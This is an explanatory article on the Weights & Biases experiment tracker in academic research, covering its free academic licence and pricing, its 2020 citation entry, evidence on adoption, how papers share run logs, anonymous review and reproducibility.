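# Weights &amp; Biases in academic research: free access, the 2020 citation and shared experiment logs

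## How W&amp;B records experiments and who gets it free

Weights & Biases (W&B, or wandb after its Python library) is a commercial service that records machine learning experiments. Researchers train a model by running a script that adjusts the model's parameters over many steps. They usually run the script several times, changing the learning rate (how far the parameters move at each step), the random seed or the version of the dataset, and compare the results. After fifty runs, hardly anyone remembers which settings gave which result. Experiment trackers such as W&B save the settings, measurements and files from each run, so that the researcher can look them up months later and colleagues can see them.

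Lukas Biewald, Chris Van Pelt and Shawn Lewis founded W&B in 2017. CoreWeave, which rents out cloud computing power for AI, announced on 5 May 2025 that it had completed its purchase of the firm, according to AIwire's *CoreWeave Completes Acquisition of Weights & Biases* (2025).

### One run from start to finish

A doctoral student who wants a record of training a small language model would add about five lines to the training script, going by the sample code in Weights & Biases' *Free for students, educators, and academic researchers. Always*. The first line calls `wandb.init`, which starts a run, W&B's record of one execution of a script. The call also names the run's project, a collection of runs under one web address.

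The script then saves its inputs in the run's config. A line such as `config.learning_rate = 0.01` stores the learning rate, and the student can store the seed and the dataset version in the same way. During training, the script repeatedly calls `wandb.log({"loss": loss})` to send W&B the current loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and W&B plots the values as a curve. If the script uses the Trainer from Hugging Face, a company whose libraries many researchers use, the student only has to set one option and logging starts automatically.

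Models and datasets take up more room than curves and settings, and W&B keeps them as artifacts, which are versioned files that belong to a run. An artifact can also be a reference to a file on another server, in which case W&B stores only a description of the file. When the job ends, the student has a page with the config, curves and files, next to every other run in the project. From there the student can build a report, a web page that combines text with charts from the runs. Anyone can open a public project, while a private one is limited to people with access.

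W&B sells a second product, Weave, to people who build applications with language models. Weave records the model's inputs and outputs, and W&B meters it by data volume.

### The academic licence

W&B states who qualifies for free access in two places, and the wording differs. On its price list, *Pricing that works for everyone*, the company offers a free Pro licence to academic institutions whose research has no connection to a for-profit entity. The licence is intended for students, professors and postdoctoral researchers, and requires an active email address from an academic institution.

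Weights & Biases' *Master Service Agreement* (2026), in its 29 June text, lets employees and students of accredited educational institutions use W&B free for coursework, teaching, academic research or non-professional purposes. This includes people the price list leaves out, such as a research engineer on a university payroll who is neither a professor nor a postdoc. The agreement is stricter than the price list in other respects, ruling out commercial use, government research, and consulting for any company, government body or nonprofit. W&B can ask for proof of enrolment or employment, and it charges customers standard prices if it decides they have exceeded the plan's limits or used the licence commercially.

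ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to terms of service, recorded that the company revised the contract again on 4 August. The provisions it indexed from the 14 October version still included the ban on commercial use of the academic licence.

These were the terms in September 2026:

| | Free | Pro | Academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $0 | from $60 a month | $0 |
| Meant for | personal development, small projects | teams with fewer than 50 employees | students and staff of academic institutions |
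| Seats for training models | up to 5 | up to 10 | up to 100 |
| Cloud storage | 5 GB | 100 GB, then $0.03 per GB a month | 200 GB, then $0.03 per GB a month |
| Weave data per month | 1 GB | 1.5 GB, then $0.10 per MB | up to 25 GB |
| Tracked hours | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

Academic users also get the Pro features that the Free plan lacks, including unlimited teams, control over what each team can see, and priority support. The April 2026 version of Weights & Biases' *Pricing that works for everyone* listed 100 GB of storage for academics near the top but 200 GB in the answers at the bottom. By September, it listed 200 GB in both places.

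The charge for tracked hours used to be the main reason for a research group to want the academic licence. A tracked hour is one hour of wall-clock time for one recorded run, regardless of hardware. A group that trained 40 models in parallel for 120 hours each would finish in five days but use 40 × 120 = 4,800 tracked hours. On the April price list, Pro covered 500 hours a month and each further hour cost $1, so the group would have owed $4,300 on top of its subscription. With the academic licence, it would have owed nothing.

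That difference no longer exists because W&B has stopped billing for tracked hours. They are unlimited on all plans, according to Weights & Biases' *Manage billing settings*, and the September price list doesn't mention them. The change is hard to date because in April the company's documentation already said tracked hours were unlimited, while its price list still included the $1 charge.

The academic licence still provides more seats and more storage, but the largest saving at current prices is on Weave. A Pro customer who sends 25 GB of Weave data in a month exceeds the allowance by 23.5 GB, which costs about $2,350 at $0.10 per megabyte, before any volume discount. A group that trains models without using Weave saves far less.

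Storage is cheap on either plan. Suppose a group keeps 500 GB of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. At two bytes per parameter, 500 GB holds about 250 copies of a billion-parameter model. The academic allowance covers the first 200 GB, and the other 300 GB cost 300 × $0.03 = $9 a month. On Pro, the group would pay $12 a month for the 400 GB over the allowance, on top of the $60 subscription.

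W&B averages storage over the last 30 days, so deleting files lowers the total that counts. A group that holds 500 GB for 12 days and then deletes all of it averages 200 GB and owes nothing. References to files on the university's own servers don't count. The cloud limits also don't apply to academics who host W&B on their own machines.

W&B advertises the academic plan as free forever, but its June contract lets it change, suspend or end any free plan at any time without notice. The contract also caps W&B's liability for anything it provides free at $200. The same clause lets W&B use the data of free and academic customers for testing and development. Paying customers grant a similar right, letting W&B use their data to improve the service and develop new products. Nobody, including medical researchers, may upload patient data without W&B's written consent. Customers must export their own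 data before the contract ends, so it is risky to keep the only copy of a trained model there.

### From "Academic & Open Source" to a CoreWeave login

Weights & Biases' *Academic & Open Source* describes the early version of the free plan. It dates from 2020 or later, since the company asks users there to cite its 2020 entry. The plan included unlimited private projects, 100 GB of storage and up to 50 simultaneous runs, enough for the 40 parallel runs above. Private teams were also free, but researchers had to write to W&B to get them. Today's licence has twice the storage and no published cap on simultaneous runs. Its name no longer includes "Open Source", and none of its conditions mention it.

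At one stage W&B gave personal accounts unlimited tracked hours but allowed a free team only 250. In the company forum thread *Tracked hours difference in personal account vs team usage?*, danieltakeshi asked how the two allowances fitted together. A staff member replied that the limit applied to any run created in the team, and offered to take the user out of the team so that runs would go to the personal account. That is reasonable for someone working alone, but it doesn't suit a research group that wants its runs in one shared place. The 40 parallel runs would have used up the team's 250 tracked hours in a little over six hours.

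Some students found out about the limit only when they hit it. In the forum thread *How to access an organization which has completed '250' tracked hours?*, a university student reports that their free subscription had run out and that they could not retrieve any earlier work, including trained models. W&B staff fixed the account and apologised. nkluge-correa had signed up with a university address but created a "work" team without knowing that academic teams were different, and after reaching the limit feared losing the run history. Staff pointed to the application button on the price list, which led to a page with no instructions for applying. Other university users asked for the same upgrade in the thread, and one of them had found a locked or empty page at that link. Staff offered to review the first user's case by hand.

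A few forum posts aren't enough to estimate how many groups this happened to, but they do show that being eligible gave no protection by itself. W&B treated a university team as an ordinary free team, with the usual limit, until it approved the team's application.

By September 2025 the academic plan had the same main terms as now, with unlimited hours and 200 GB. That month's version of Weights & Biases' *Pricing that works for everyone* listed the Pro plan as starting at $50 a month, with 500 tracked hours included.

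The need to apply separately returned in a different form in 2026. Weights & Biases is moving older personal accounts into the structure that newer accounts already have, according to a notice it lists among its August 2026 articles. Each account becomes a team inside a new organisation named after the username. Projects, runs and artifacts stay where they are, and existing links keep working. The new organisation gets a 30-day Pro trial, then drops to the Free plan unless its owner upgrades.

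An academic subscription doesn't carry over to the new organisation. A university group with an academic plan keeps it, but the organisation W&B has created from a student's personal account needs its own application. The student can use the same email address for both. Someone with 60 GB of old personal runs who misses the notice will be moved after the trial to a plan that allows 5 GB. W&B says it deletes no data as part of the move, but the notice doesn't cover what happens to accounts over the new limit.

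An academic plan that seems to have disappeared may still exist, so Weights & Biases advises users to look for the old organisation in the menu at the top right before writing to support. It also warns that an email address can belong to only one account. A researcher whose university address is registered to a forgotten second account must ask W&B to delete that account, which also deletes its projects and runs.

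Applications for the W&B academic plan now go through a CoreWeave login, which opens from the "Academic Research" entry in the site menu of CoreWeave (2026). Weights & Biases' *Can I get an academic plan as a student?* gives the older directions, which are to apply from the price list or to start a 30-day trial and convert it to an academic plan. Weights & Biases moved its sign-in page to a CoreWeave address on 30 September 2026 and kept the same usernames, passwords and projects. W&B is now part of CoreWeave Forge, a set of tools for running, evaluating and improving AI agents. In *CoreWeave Forge speeds up the AI improvement loop*, Faye (2026) describes Forge as a shared workflow for business and machine learning teams.

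CoreWeave's menu describes the programme as access to AI tools and cloud GPUs, the chips that train models, but W&B's list of what the academic licence includes doesn't mention GPU time. Researchers also don't have to train on CoreWeave's machines, because CoreWeave committed when it bought W&B to letting customers use W&B with any infrastructure provider.

### Who falls outside

Research institutions don't always qualify for free academic access. DESY, the German national centre for particle accelerators in Hamburg, warns in its notice *wandb, cometML, neptune AI and alike* that companies often don't regard it as an academic institution, and that its members and users cannot use W&B for free. It asks them not to use W&B or two similar trackers unless they have clear proof that their use is free or they are paying customers.

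This fits the contract. DESY is a publicly funded research centre, not an accredited educational institution, and the exclusion of government research may also count against it. It has far more than 50 employees, which makes it too large for the Pro plan and leaves the Enterprise plan at a negotiated price. A doctoral student who works at DESY but is enrolled at a university would seem to qualify as a student under the contract. The DESY notice makes no exception for such students, so it would be safer for them to get a written answer from W&B.

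Students at Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal, can ask its IT desk for a place in its W&B organisation if their supervisors are core professors. Mila's instructions, *Weight and Biases (WandB)*, say they sign in with a Mila address through the institute's single sign-on. W&B lists single sign-on as an Enterprise feature, so Mila probably has an Enterprise agreement rather than the standard academic licence, although the instructions don't name the plan.

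W&B publishes no rule for independent researchers or nonprofit laboratories. This matters in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, because much of it takes place outside universities. Some researchers live on short grants and hold no post, and others work at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI. The price list mentions research "not connected to a for-profit entity", but that phrase qualifies "academic institutions", and the contract requires an accredited educational institution. Read literally, the terms exclude both groups, and any exception would be at W&B's discretion.

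An independent researcher can still use the Free plan, or W&B's free self-hosted version, which has one seat and is for personal projects only. A nonprofit with fewer than 50 employees can buy Pro. With 500 GB of checkpoints, it would pay at least $72 a month, while a university group with the same files would pay $9.

The contract forbids a professor who consults for a nonprofit laboratory from logging that work under the academic licence. If a doctoral student and a nonprofit researcher write a paper together, the student qualifies for the licence but, by the wording of the contract, the co-author does not. W&B does not say whether that co-author may take one of the university group's 100 seats.

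## The 2020 citation and the evidence on how widely W&B is used

Weights & Biases asks researchers who used its tools to cite them, and supplies an entry in BibTeX, the reference format that most machine learning authors use. The entry lists Lukas Biewald as the author, 2020 as the year and "Experiment Tracking with Weights and Biases" as the title. Its type is misc, BibTeX's category for works that don't fit a standard publication type. A note gives the place to get the software, and the link goes to the company's home page. The entry has no version number and no DOI, a permanent identifier that keeps a reference working after a web page moves.

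On its older academic page, Weights & Biases called the 2020 entry a citation for its website, and the link in the entry leads to the home page. The entry is easy to mistake for a citation of the white paper offered for download just below it, which has almost the same title.

### The white paper

Biewald's *Experiment Tracking with Weights & Biases* came out in January 2020 and has about two pages of text. W&B's own copy is hard to find now, but a user has posted a copy on the document-sharing site Scribd.

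Biewald starts from version control, the practice of saving each change to a program so that developers can go back to an earlier state. Programmers take it for granted, but according to Biewald, most researchers who trained models at the time did it haphazardly or not at all. He considers this a major factor in machine learning's reproducibility problems. Releasing code with a paper wasn't enough, because repeating results such as those of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, would cost millions of dollars. Most experiments also went unpublished, so researchers wasted resources repeating them.

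Saving the finished model doesn't solve this. Biewald compares it to keeping only the compiled program in version control. W&B also tries to record what went into the model: the training code, the settings, the data and possibly the software environment. The library starts a separate process that writes to a local folder and then copies the data to W&B's servers, so a bad connection doesn't slow training or lose data. Researchers can extract everything through a programming interface if they want a chart that W&B doesn't offer.

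Biewald also wanted people to share results between organisations. Public reports would let readers see in detail how a model was trained, and benchmark pages would collect different organisations' results on a single task, such as a code-search challenge from GitHub.

The 2020 citation is to a product description by Biewald, co-founder of the company that sells W&B. He didn't test whether researchers reproduce more results with W&B than without it. He makes a similar case in *Machine Learning Experiment Tracking*, a June 2020 article, using examples from customers. Toyota Research, for instance, used the link to a W&B experiment as the official record of every model it built. Authors can cite the product description to credit the tool, but neither text is evidence that tracking makes research more reproducible.

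### How the entry compares with citation guidelines

In 2015 and 2016, a working group of FORCE11, a group concerned with research communication, drew up six principles for citing software. Authors should cite software on the same basis as papers, according to the wording in *Software Citation in Theory and Practice* (2018). Identifiers should outlast the software they describe, and a citation should help readers find the specific version used. W&B's entry helps with the first of these by giving authors something to put in the reference list, but it doesn't help with the other two.

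Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Best practices in software citation*, give more practical advice from a NASA-funded workshop. They prefer BibTeX's `software` entry type but accept `misc` where a journal's system doesn't support it. They want a version number and, where there is one, a DOI. They consider a bare web address inadequate because it isn't permanent and indexing systems can't process it.

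The library has since reached at least version 0.27.0, according to Weights & Biases' *wandb 0.27.0*. A researcher who used that version would cite the same entry as one who used the January 2020 release. Authors can add the version number, but it identifies only the Python library, not the separate website software that stores the runs and draws the charts. On the cloud service, W&B decides when to update that software.

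Van-Lane and colleagues recommend that developers make correct citation easier by depositing each release with Zenodo, a research archive that issues DOIs, and by putting a citation file in the code repository. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, listed no citation file for W&B's repository, *wandb/wandb*, in May 2025. The repository's introductory text doesn't include W&B's citation request either, so someone who finds the tool through GitHub may never see it.

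It is also debatable whether a paper needs to cite W&B. Van-Lane and colleagues treat citation as credit for work that mattered to the results, which usually excludes operating systems, compilers and text editors. W&B is similar to those tools when it only records a loss curve, because the model would be the same without it. The case for citing W&B is stronger if the authors used sweeps, its automated search over settings, because the search helped choose the settings they reported.

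### Why citation counts and use differ

Many researchers mention software without citing it. In a sample of 90 biology articles that Howison and Bullard checked by hand, only 31–43% of software mentions came with a formal citation, and Van-Lane and colleagues report rates of 16–25% from larger studies. If machine learning papers followed the same pattern, 1,000 mentions of W&B would produce between 160 and 430 citations. This estimate leaves out research that used W&B without mentioning it. The biology figures may not carry over to machine learning, but they show how far citations can fall short of mentions.

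Indexes lose some of the citations that authors make. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (Mockus, 2026) reports a finding by Schindler and colleagues that Semantic Scholar, a large index of papers, drops 22.9% of direct references to software and attaches wrong details to about 16% of those it keeps. Mockus also describes a study of lme4, a widely used statistics package, whose citations were split among more than 100 inconsistent forms. Counting only one of the items cited for lme4 captured about half the total.

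Citations of W&B are probably less split among different entries than those of lme4, because W&B recommends a single entry. Authors still create variants when they name the company as the author, write "&" for "and" or cite the white paper. Without a DOI, an index has to match these variants by their text.

Other citations don't reflect use. In *PyExperimenter*, Tornede, Tornede and colleagues (2023) present their own tool for running and recording experiments. They cite Biewald's entry in a list of nine existing trackers and again when they describe W&B's sweeps as limited. A citation index counts this paper like any other, although it cites W&B only as a competing tool. Van-Lane and colleagues suggest recording whether a paper uses a program, mentions it or builds on it, which would distinguish such citations from those that reflect use.

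An alternative is to search the full text of papers. *The software space of science* (2026) relies on a large body of software mentions and treats each one as a signal of use. This method would find authors who used W&B and named it without citing it. It would also count *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), which has a paragraph on W&B in a list of available tools. A search for the full name would also match unrelated papers, because "weights and biases" is the ordinary term for the parameters of a neural network. Searching for "wandb" avoids that problem but misses authors who write only the full name.

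W&B reports "500+ papers" citing the tool on its academic and scientific research pages, without giving a date or method. A reliable dated count from Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar is hard to find, and it is unclear whether OpenAlex has a usable one. The academic page also advertises more than 500,000 practitioners, about 1,000 for every citing paper, but this ratio can't show how often academic users cite the tool because most practitioners presumably don't write papers.

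### W&B and MLflow on GitHub

Code is a more direct sign of use than citations. *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?* (Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues, 2026) compares eight frameworks for managing machine learning models: BentoML, Deepchecks, Evidently AI, Kedro, Metaflow, MLflow, Prefect and W&B. MLflow is the closest to W&B because it also records the settings and results of each run.

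They began with GitHub's lists of dependents, the repositories that declare a given package as a requirement. To exclude toy projects, they dropped every repository with fewer than 10 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). They also removed tutorials, code books and examples, identified by their names and descriptions, and kept only Python projects. Finally, they downloaded the remaining repositories and checked whether any script or notebook imported the framework.

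| | W&B | MLflow | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents on GitHub's lists | 5,692 | 35,297 | 53,925 |
| Left after the filters | 688 | 644 | 1,557 |
| Import the framework | 447 | 400 | 969 |

The last figure for all eight frameworks is smaller than the sum of their separate totals because 29 projects used more than one. None of those 29 used W&B.

MLflow started with six times as many dependents as W&B but finished with fewer, because the filters kept 12% of W&B's repositories and less than 2% of MLflow's. The import check made little difference to the order, since about two-thirds of the remaining projects passed it for either tool. MLflow's list must therefore have contained far more repositories that were obscure, instructional or not mainly in Python. Zampetti and colleagues report only the combined effect of the filters, so it isn't clear which filter mattered most.

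MLflow leads by a wide margin among all public repositories that list either tool, while W&B leads slightly, by 47 projects, among those with a minimum number of stars. A different minimum might reverse W&B's lead. The minimum also excludes real academic work, such as the code for a thesis that only three people have starred.

The import check can also miss projects that log to W&B through Hugging Face's Trainer, because their own code may never import the library. Of the 447 projects that did import it, 406 used W&B to follow experiments as they ran, 388 used its features for training, and only 40 used its functions for saving. Most of these projects therefore seem to use W&B more for charts and settings than for the full record that Biewald described.

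Counting GitHub projects also doesn't show how many papers involve W&B, because many projects have no paper and many papers have no public code. To count those papers, researchers would have to start from the papers themselves, as in *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025). For that study, researchers downloaded the 2014 to 2024 papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference, extracted the links to GitHub and looked for signs of good engineering practice in the repositories. A search for W&B could follow the same steps, but it would miss papers without code and would show only that the code can log to W&B, not that the authors used it for the published results.

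Zampetti and colleagues left out TensorBoard, the visualisation tool that comes with Google's TensorFlow library, so their figures don't show that W&B is the most used tracker overall. Panourgia, Plessas and colleagues (2023) included TensorBoard in *Good Tools are Half the Work*. They collected their data in October 2023 by going through Python deep learning repositories in descending order of stars, which gave them 278 applied projects. TensorBoard appeared in 128 of these (46.0%), W&B in 18 (6.5%) and MLflow in 10 (3.6%). At least four of the W&B projects also used TensorBoard.

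Those figures are three years old and come from very popular projects, some of them begun before W&B was well known. They can't be compared directly with the 2026 figures because the samples and the lists of tools differ. W&B is somewhat ahead of MLflow in both samples, though the difference between 18 projects and 10 is too small to mean much.

### Whether free access caused the adoption

TensorBoard and MLflow are open source and free for everyone, so W&B's academic licence can't have given it a price advantage over them. At most, the licence removed a price disadvantage and added free hosting on W&B's servers.

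*Soundbay* (Bressler, Galor and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to linking W&B's price with its adoption. The researchers built an open-source framework for detecting whale calls and other animal sounds, and made W&B its default tracker. When describing that choice, they mention that W&B "offers a free service for individuals", but they don't give this as their reason, and they are referring to individual accounts, not the academic licence. They also call W&B popular and use its sweeps to search for good settings, so its popularity or the sweeps could have influenced them as much as the price.

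Their choice also affects other people. A biologist who trains a model with Soundbay gets W&B unless they change the default, even if they have never compared trackers or checked prices. Built-in support in larger libraries can spread the tool in a similar way. W&B provides integrations for the machine learning libraries Keras and XGBoost and for Hugging Face's Trainer, and claims to work with more than 9,000 machine learning repositories.

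Ease of setup is another plausible cause. Zampetti and colleagues use it to explain why trackers are more common than Prefect, Metaflow and Kedro, which require developers to reorganise their code into connected steps. This helps explain why people use a tracker, but not why they choose W&B, because MLflow is about as quick to add. The number of features doesn't seem to explain the choice either. Panourgia and colleagues found no correlation between how many features a tool had and how many projects used it, and TensorBoard had only 40% of the features on their list, compared with 71% for W&B.

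Free access probably matters most to students, few of whom would pay for Pro, but we don't know whether it brought many of them to W&B. W&B advertises the free plan and the five-line setup on the same page, so a rise in academic users after that page appeared wouldn't show which of the two attracted them. W&B's figure of 500,000 practitioners doesn't distinguish academics from other users.

A survey of researchers could cover why they picked their tracker and what they would use if W&B charged them. Another test would be to compare the trackers in code published by DESY's staff, who can't use W&B free, and by university physicists, who can and who do similar work with the same libraries. If free access drives adoption, W&B should be clearly rarer in the DESY code.

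## How papers share W&B runs, with cases from alignment and interpretability

A published work can cite W&B in its reference list, mention it in the methods section, include W&B logging calls in its released code, or provide a public link to runs or a report. Many works combine these, but only the link gives readers the authors' own measurements.

Readers can't inspect a paper's runs from a reference entry for W&B or from a sentence in the methods section, though the sentence may describe what the authors used W&B for, such as a sweep over learning rates.

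Released code is more useful. Its `wandb.log` calls show which measurements the script records, and the code often includes the name of the project they are logged to. Anyone who runs the script gets a new run in their own account, but the authors' original runs may still be private or deleted.

Readers can open every run's page in a public W&B project, but a view-only link to a report from a private project gives them less access. Visitors without a login can read values off the report's charts, zoom in and scroll through a table's columns, but they can't make new charts or open a run's page. This means they can't check the settings behind a plotted value unless the authors included them in the report.

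### Two interpretability papers and an evaluation tool

Interpretability researchers study how a neural network computes its outputs. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) asked whether those features are the ones that matter for the model's output. Researchers normally train the autoencoder to reproduce the activity at one layer. Braun and colleagues instead fed its reconstruction back into the model and trained it to keep the model's predictions the same. At one layer of GPT-2 small, their autoencoder needed an average of about 28 active features per input, compared with about 69 for a standard one, and did almost the same damage to the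 model's predictions.

The paper cites Biewald's 2020 entry and links a W&B report that leads to the training metrics for all its runs. Its detailed analysis covers only three autoencoders, picked because they affected the model's predictions by similar amounts. The main charts draw on many more, trained with different penalties on the number of active features, and the team also compared learning rates before choosing one for each method. Readers can use the report to inspect the runs behind the charts without training anything, which saves a lot of computing because the new method takes 2 to 3.5 times as long as the standard one. The trained autoencoders are on Hugging Face, and W&B adds their training history.

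Three of the four authors worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The fourth, Jordan Taylor, was at the University of Queensland and in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Read literally, W&B's current academic terms would cover only Taylor.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, asked whether a network's weights, rather than its activity, can be split into simple parts that researchers can study separately. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices. For each input, small helper networks predict how much of each part the model can lose without changing its output. Training removes random amounts within those limits and penalises any change in the output. They tested the method on toy models, which are small enough for researchers to work out what the right parts should be. The method recovered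 those parts with small errors, including in models that an earlier method had failed to decompose.

Their paper links to a W&B report with additional figures and training logs, and lists the settings in an appendix. The paper leaves some results unexplained. In the models with two and three layers, the results depended on the random seed. In the two-layer model, the parts also contributed slightly more than they should have, possibly because of poorly chosen settings. A researcher investigating these results could start with the logs instead of repeating the training.

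The 2025 paper does not list Biewald in its references, so a count of Biewald citations would include the 2024 paper but not this one. Yet both papers link to W&B reports, and Braun and Sharkey worked on both.

Alignment researchers also use W&B for evaluations, which test things like whether a finished model will help with a dangerous request. Many run these tests in Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The Inspect WandB add-on sends records of the tests to W&B, where researchers can compare them. Its connection to W&B's experiment tracker is on by default, but users have to name a project to receive the records, and they can also set the team or username that owns it.

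If a paper's code includes this add-on, a reader can tell that the code was set up to log evaluations and may find the project's name, but can't see the scores unless the authors make the project public. Three examples are too few to show how common any of these practices is in alignment research.

### Larger releases of training records

The two interpretability papers each share the records of one study. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) presents a shared collection for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Papers in this field usually compare a new method with older ones but rarely include the raw data behind their learning curves, so other researchers have to repeat the old experiments or read values off a figure.

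When the paper came out, the collection held nearly 25,000 runs and 72,000 hours of tracking, or about three hours per run. All the runs are under one W&B team, `openrlbenchmark`, which has separate projects for different software libraries and original implementations. The runs include rewards and losses, settings that change during training, and hardware measurements such as GPU memory and temperature.

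Researchers can query the collection with a command-line tool that takes the project, algorithm, task and measurement, fetches the matching runs and draws the chart. For anything the tool doesn't cover, they can write a short Python script that uses W&B's own interface. For example, `wandb.Api().run("openrlbenchmark/sb3/0a1kqgev")` fetches one run, and the run's `history` function returns the recorded values.

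Huang and colleagues used the collection to test a change to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. PPO estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and they wanted to know whether a simpler estimate would work as well. They used existing runs as the baseline, so they did not have to train it themselves. They retrieved the code and commands behind those runs, changed only the estimate, and trained three new runs on each of 15 tasks. The simpler estimate did worse on Atari games and about as well on the other tasks.

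Users still have to know the libraries, because different projects can use different names for the same measurement. The collection also has no version history for its runs, so researchers should record the IDs of the runs they use.

Huang and colleagues also looked at what other reinforcement learning projects share. Several libraries publish only summaries or charts. TF-Agents linked to records on TensorBoard.dev, but the hosting service's closure made it uncertain whether those records would stay available. Sample Factory was among the most open projects, sharing full data on W&B and some trained agents on Hugging Face.

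Marin, an open language model project from Stanford, publishes records of much larger training jobs. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, call it an "open lab" that shares its data, code, experiments, hyperparameters and training logs. Its training runs are on W&B, and each experiment has a discussion page on GitHub. The page for Marin's 32-billion-parameter model links to the W&B logs, the code and a retrospective on the training. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), "every experimental detour" is also public.

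The written retrospectives explain the reasons for changes that a loss curve can only show. In its account of an earlier 8-billion-parameter model, Marin says that the team hadn't planned the training phases in advance. After 11.1 trillion tokens (the pieces of text a model trains on), the team was running short of time, so it added several new datasets and began a final phase, which ended at 12.75 trillion tokens. The team also describes the short side experiments it used to choose the data for the final phases.

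### How to publish a project

Suppose a student wants to publish the 40 runs behind a paper, but they are in a project with 200 others, including abandoned tests and a colleague's unfinished work. Making the project public would expose all 240, so the student should first move the 40 to a new project. Readers benefit if those 40 include any failed runs the paper discusses.

The settings also need checking at this stage. The Kempner Institute's *Reproducing W&B Runs*, a guide for researchers at Harvard, recommends saving every value that changes a result, including the optimiser, the seed and the dataset version. If the student left the seed out of the config, the published run may not contain it.

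Next, the student should check for secrets and personal data. W&B automatically saves whatever the script prints, which could include a password, a participant's name or a folder path with the student's username. With code saving turned on, it also uploads a list of installed packages and a file of code changes the student hadn't committed to Git, the version control system. A key pasted into the script for a quick test could end up in that file.

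W&B tells users on one documentation page to turn on code saving in their account settings, but elsewhere describes code logging as on by default. Dataset examples are logged only if the script sends them. The safest way to find out what was saved is to open the files and logs of several runs.

For future runs, setting `WANDB_DISABLE_CODE` to `true` stops W&B from collecting code, and setting `WANDB_IGNORE_GLOBS` to `*.patch` keeps uncommitted changes on the student's machine. Neither setting affects finished runs, so the student has to delete sensitive files from those runs or leave the runs out, and should replace any password or key that was uploaded.

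W&B hides the Git commit and the launch command from outsiders even in public projects, according to W&B's *How can I save the git commit associated with my run?*. This protects some private details but prevents readers from seeing which version of the code produced a run. The student can solve this by adding the commit identifier to the config or the report. Relying on this feature to protect a secret would be unwise, because in 2024 Huang and colleagues showed a tool that printed the launch command for a public run.

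The student then sets the project's visibility from the icon next to its name. W&B offers four levels:

| Visibility | Who can view the project | Who can add runs |
|---|---|---|
| Open | anyone who knows about it | anyone who knows about it |
| Public | anyone who knows about it | the team |
| Team | the team | the team |
| Restricted | invited team members | invited team members |

Public is the right choice for a paper, since Open would let strangers add runs to the published record. Runs can't be moved out of a Restricted project, so if the 40 runs started in one, the owner must first change the whole project to Team, which lets every team member see it. If a team administrator has blocked public projects, W&B suggests sharing a view-only report.

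A report is worth writing even for a public project, because 40 runs with automatically generated names are hard to follow. The student can group the charts by figure and note which runs went into each. For a private project, the report's Share button creates a link that works without a login. The link contains a secret access token, so printing it in a paper gives every reader access to the report. Before submitting the final version, the student should open each link in a browser that isn't logged in to W&B.

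### Anonymous peer review

Many machine learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. A W&B link can reveal those names because its address normally includes the account or team that owns the project. The report link in the end-to-end autoencoder paper contains the team name `sparsify`. One link in *Open RL Benchmark* contains `modanesh`, which a reader can easily match to the co-author Mohamad H. Danesh. Links like these could identify authors during review, but they aren't a problem in a published paper that names its authors.

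A new team with a neutral name anonymizes only the project's URL. The run records can still identify people because W&B stores which user created each run, and the run's settings include the computer's host name and the Git repository's URL. Released code also needs checking, since a script or a tool such as Inspect WandB may have the team's name in its settings.

ICML requires that links in authors' responses to reviewers be anonymous "both in the URL and the destination". It allows links only to figures, tables, proofs or code, with no additional text. A normal W&B report combines charts with explanations, so even an anonymous one could break the rule against additional text.

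W&B's anonymous mode, which was meant for people without an account, doesn't solve the problem. W&B deletes the results after seven days unless someone claims them, and most reviews take longer than that. Anyone with the link can claim them, including a reviewer. W&B deprecated the mode in December 2025. It tells users who want public results with a hidden author to contact its support team.

The simplest solution is to leave out the W&B link until the paper is accepted and give reviewers the data in another form. In its *Code and Data Submission Guidelines*, NeurIPS asks authors to anonymise code and data and submit them in a single zip file of less than 100 MB. Learning curves fit easily, since 40 runs with 10 measurements at each of 5,000 steps produce 2 million numbers, or about 20 MB of plain text at 10 characters per number. Model checkpoints usually won't fit, but NeurIPS lets authors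 link to large datasets through an anonymous address.

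## What shared run logs do for reproducibility

A paper's W&B project shows readers what the authors measured, but they need more than that to repeat the experiment. In *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, Gundersen calls a result reproducible if independent researchers reach the same conclusion using what the original team shared. Their output doesn't have to match exactly. A second team's classifier could mislabel different photos and still reproduce the result if it beats its rival on the same statistical test.

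To get that far, the second team needs the code, the data, the settings, the software environment, suitable hardware and the random seeds. W&B saves some of these automatically:

| Needed | W&B saves automatically | The author must add | A log can't supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Git commit (hidden from outsiders); uncommitted changes if code saving is on | a public repository and the commit identifier | code that works on another machine |
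| Data | nothing | the dataset or a reference to it, with its version | access to private or deleted data |
| Settings | launch command (hidden from outsiders) | every value that affects the result | the reasons for choosing them |
| Software environment | list of Python packages if code saving is on | system libraries and drivers, or a container with everything installed | old software that is no longer available |
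| Hardware | GPU type and usage | anything unusual about the setup | the hardware itself |
| Random seeds | nothing | every seed the script uses | identical arithmetic on a different GPU |

Seeds are easy to forget and can change a result noticeably. *The Challenge of Reproducible ML* (Rivera-Landos, Khomh and Nikanjam, 2021) describes an experiment in which performance differed by 7% between seeds, and by up to 3% when the researchers changed the order of the training data. The machine learning library JAX requires programmers to supply a seed, but in the more widely used PyTorch, setting one is optional.

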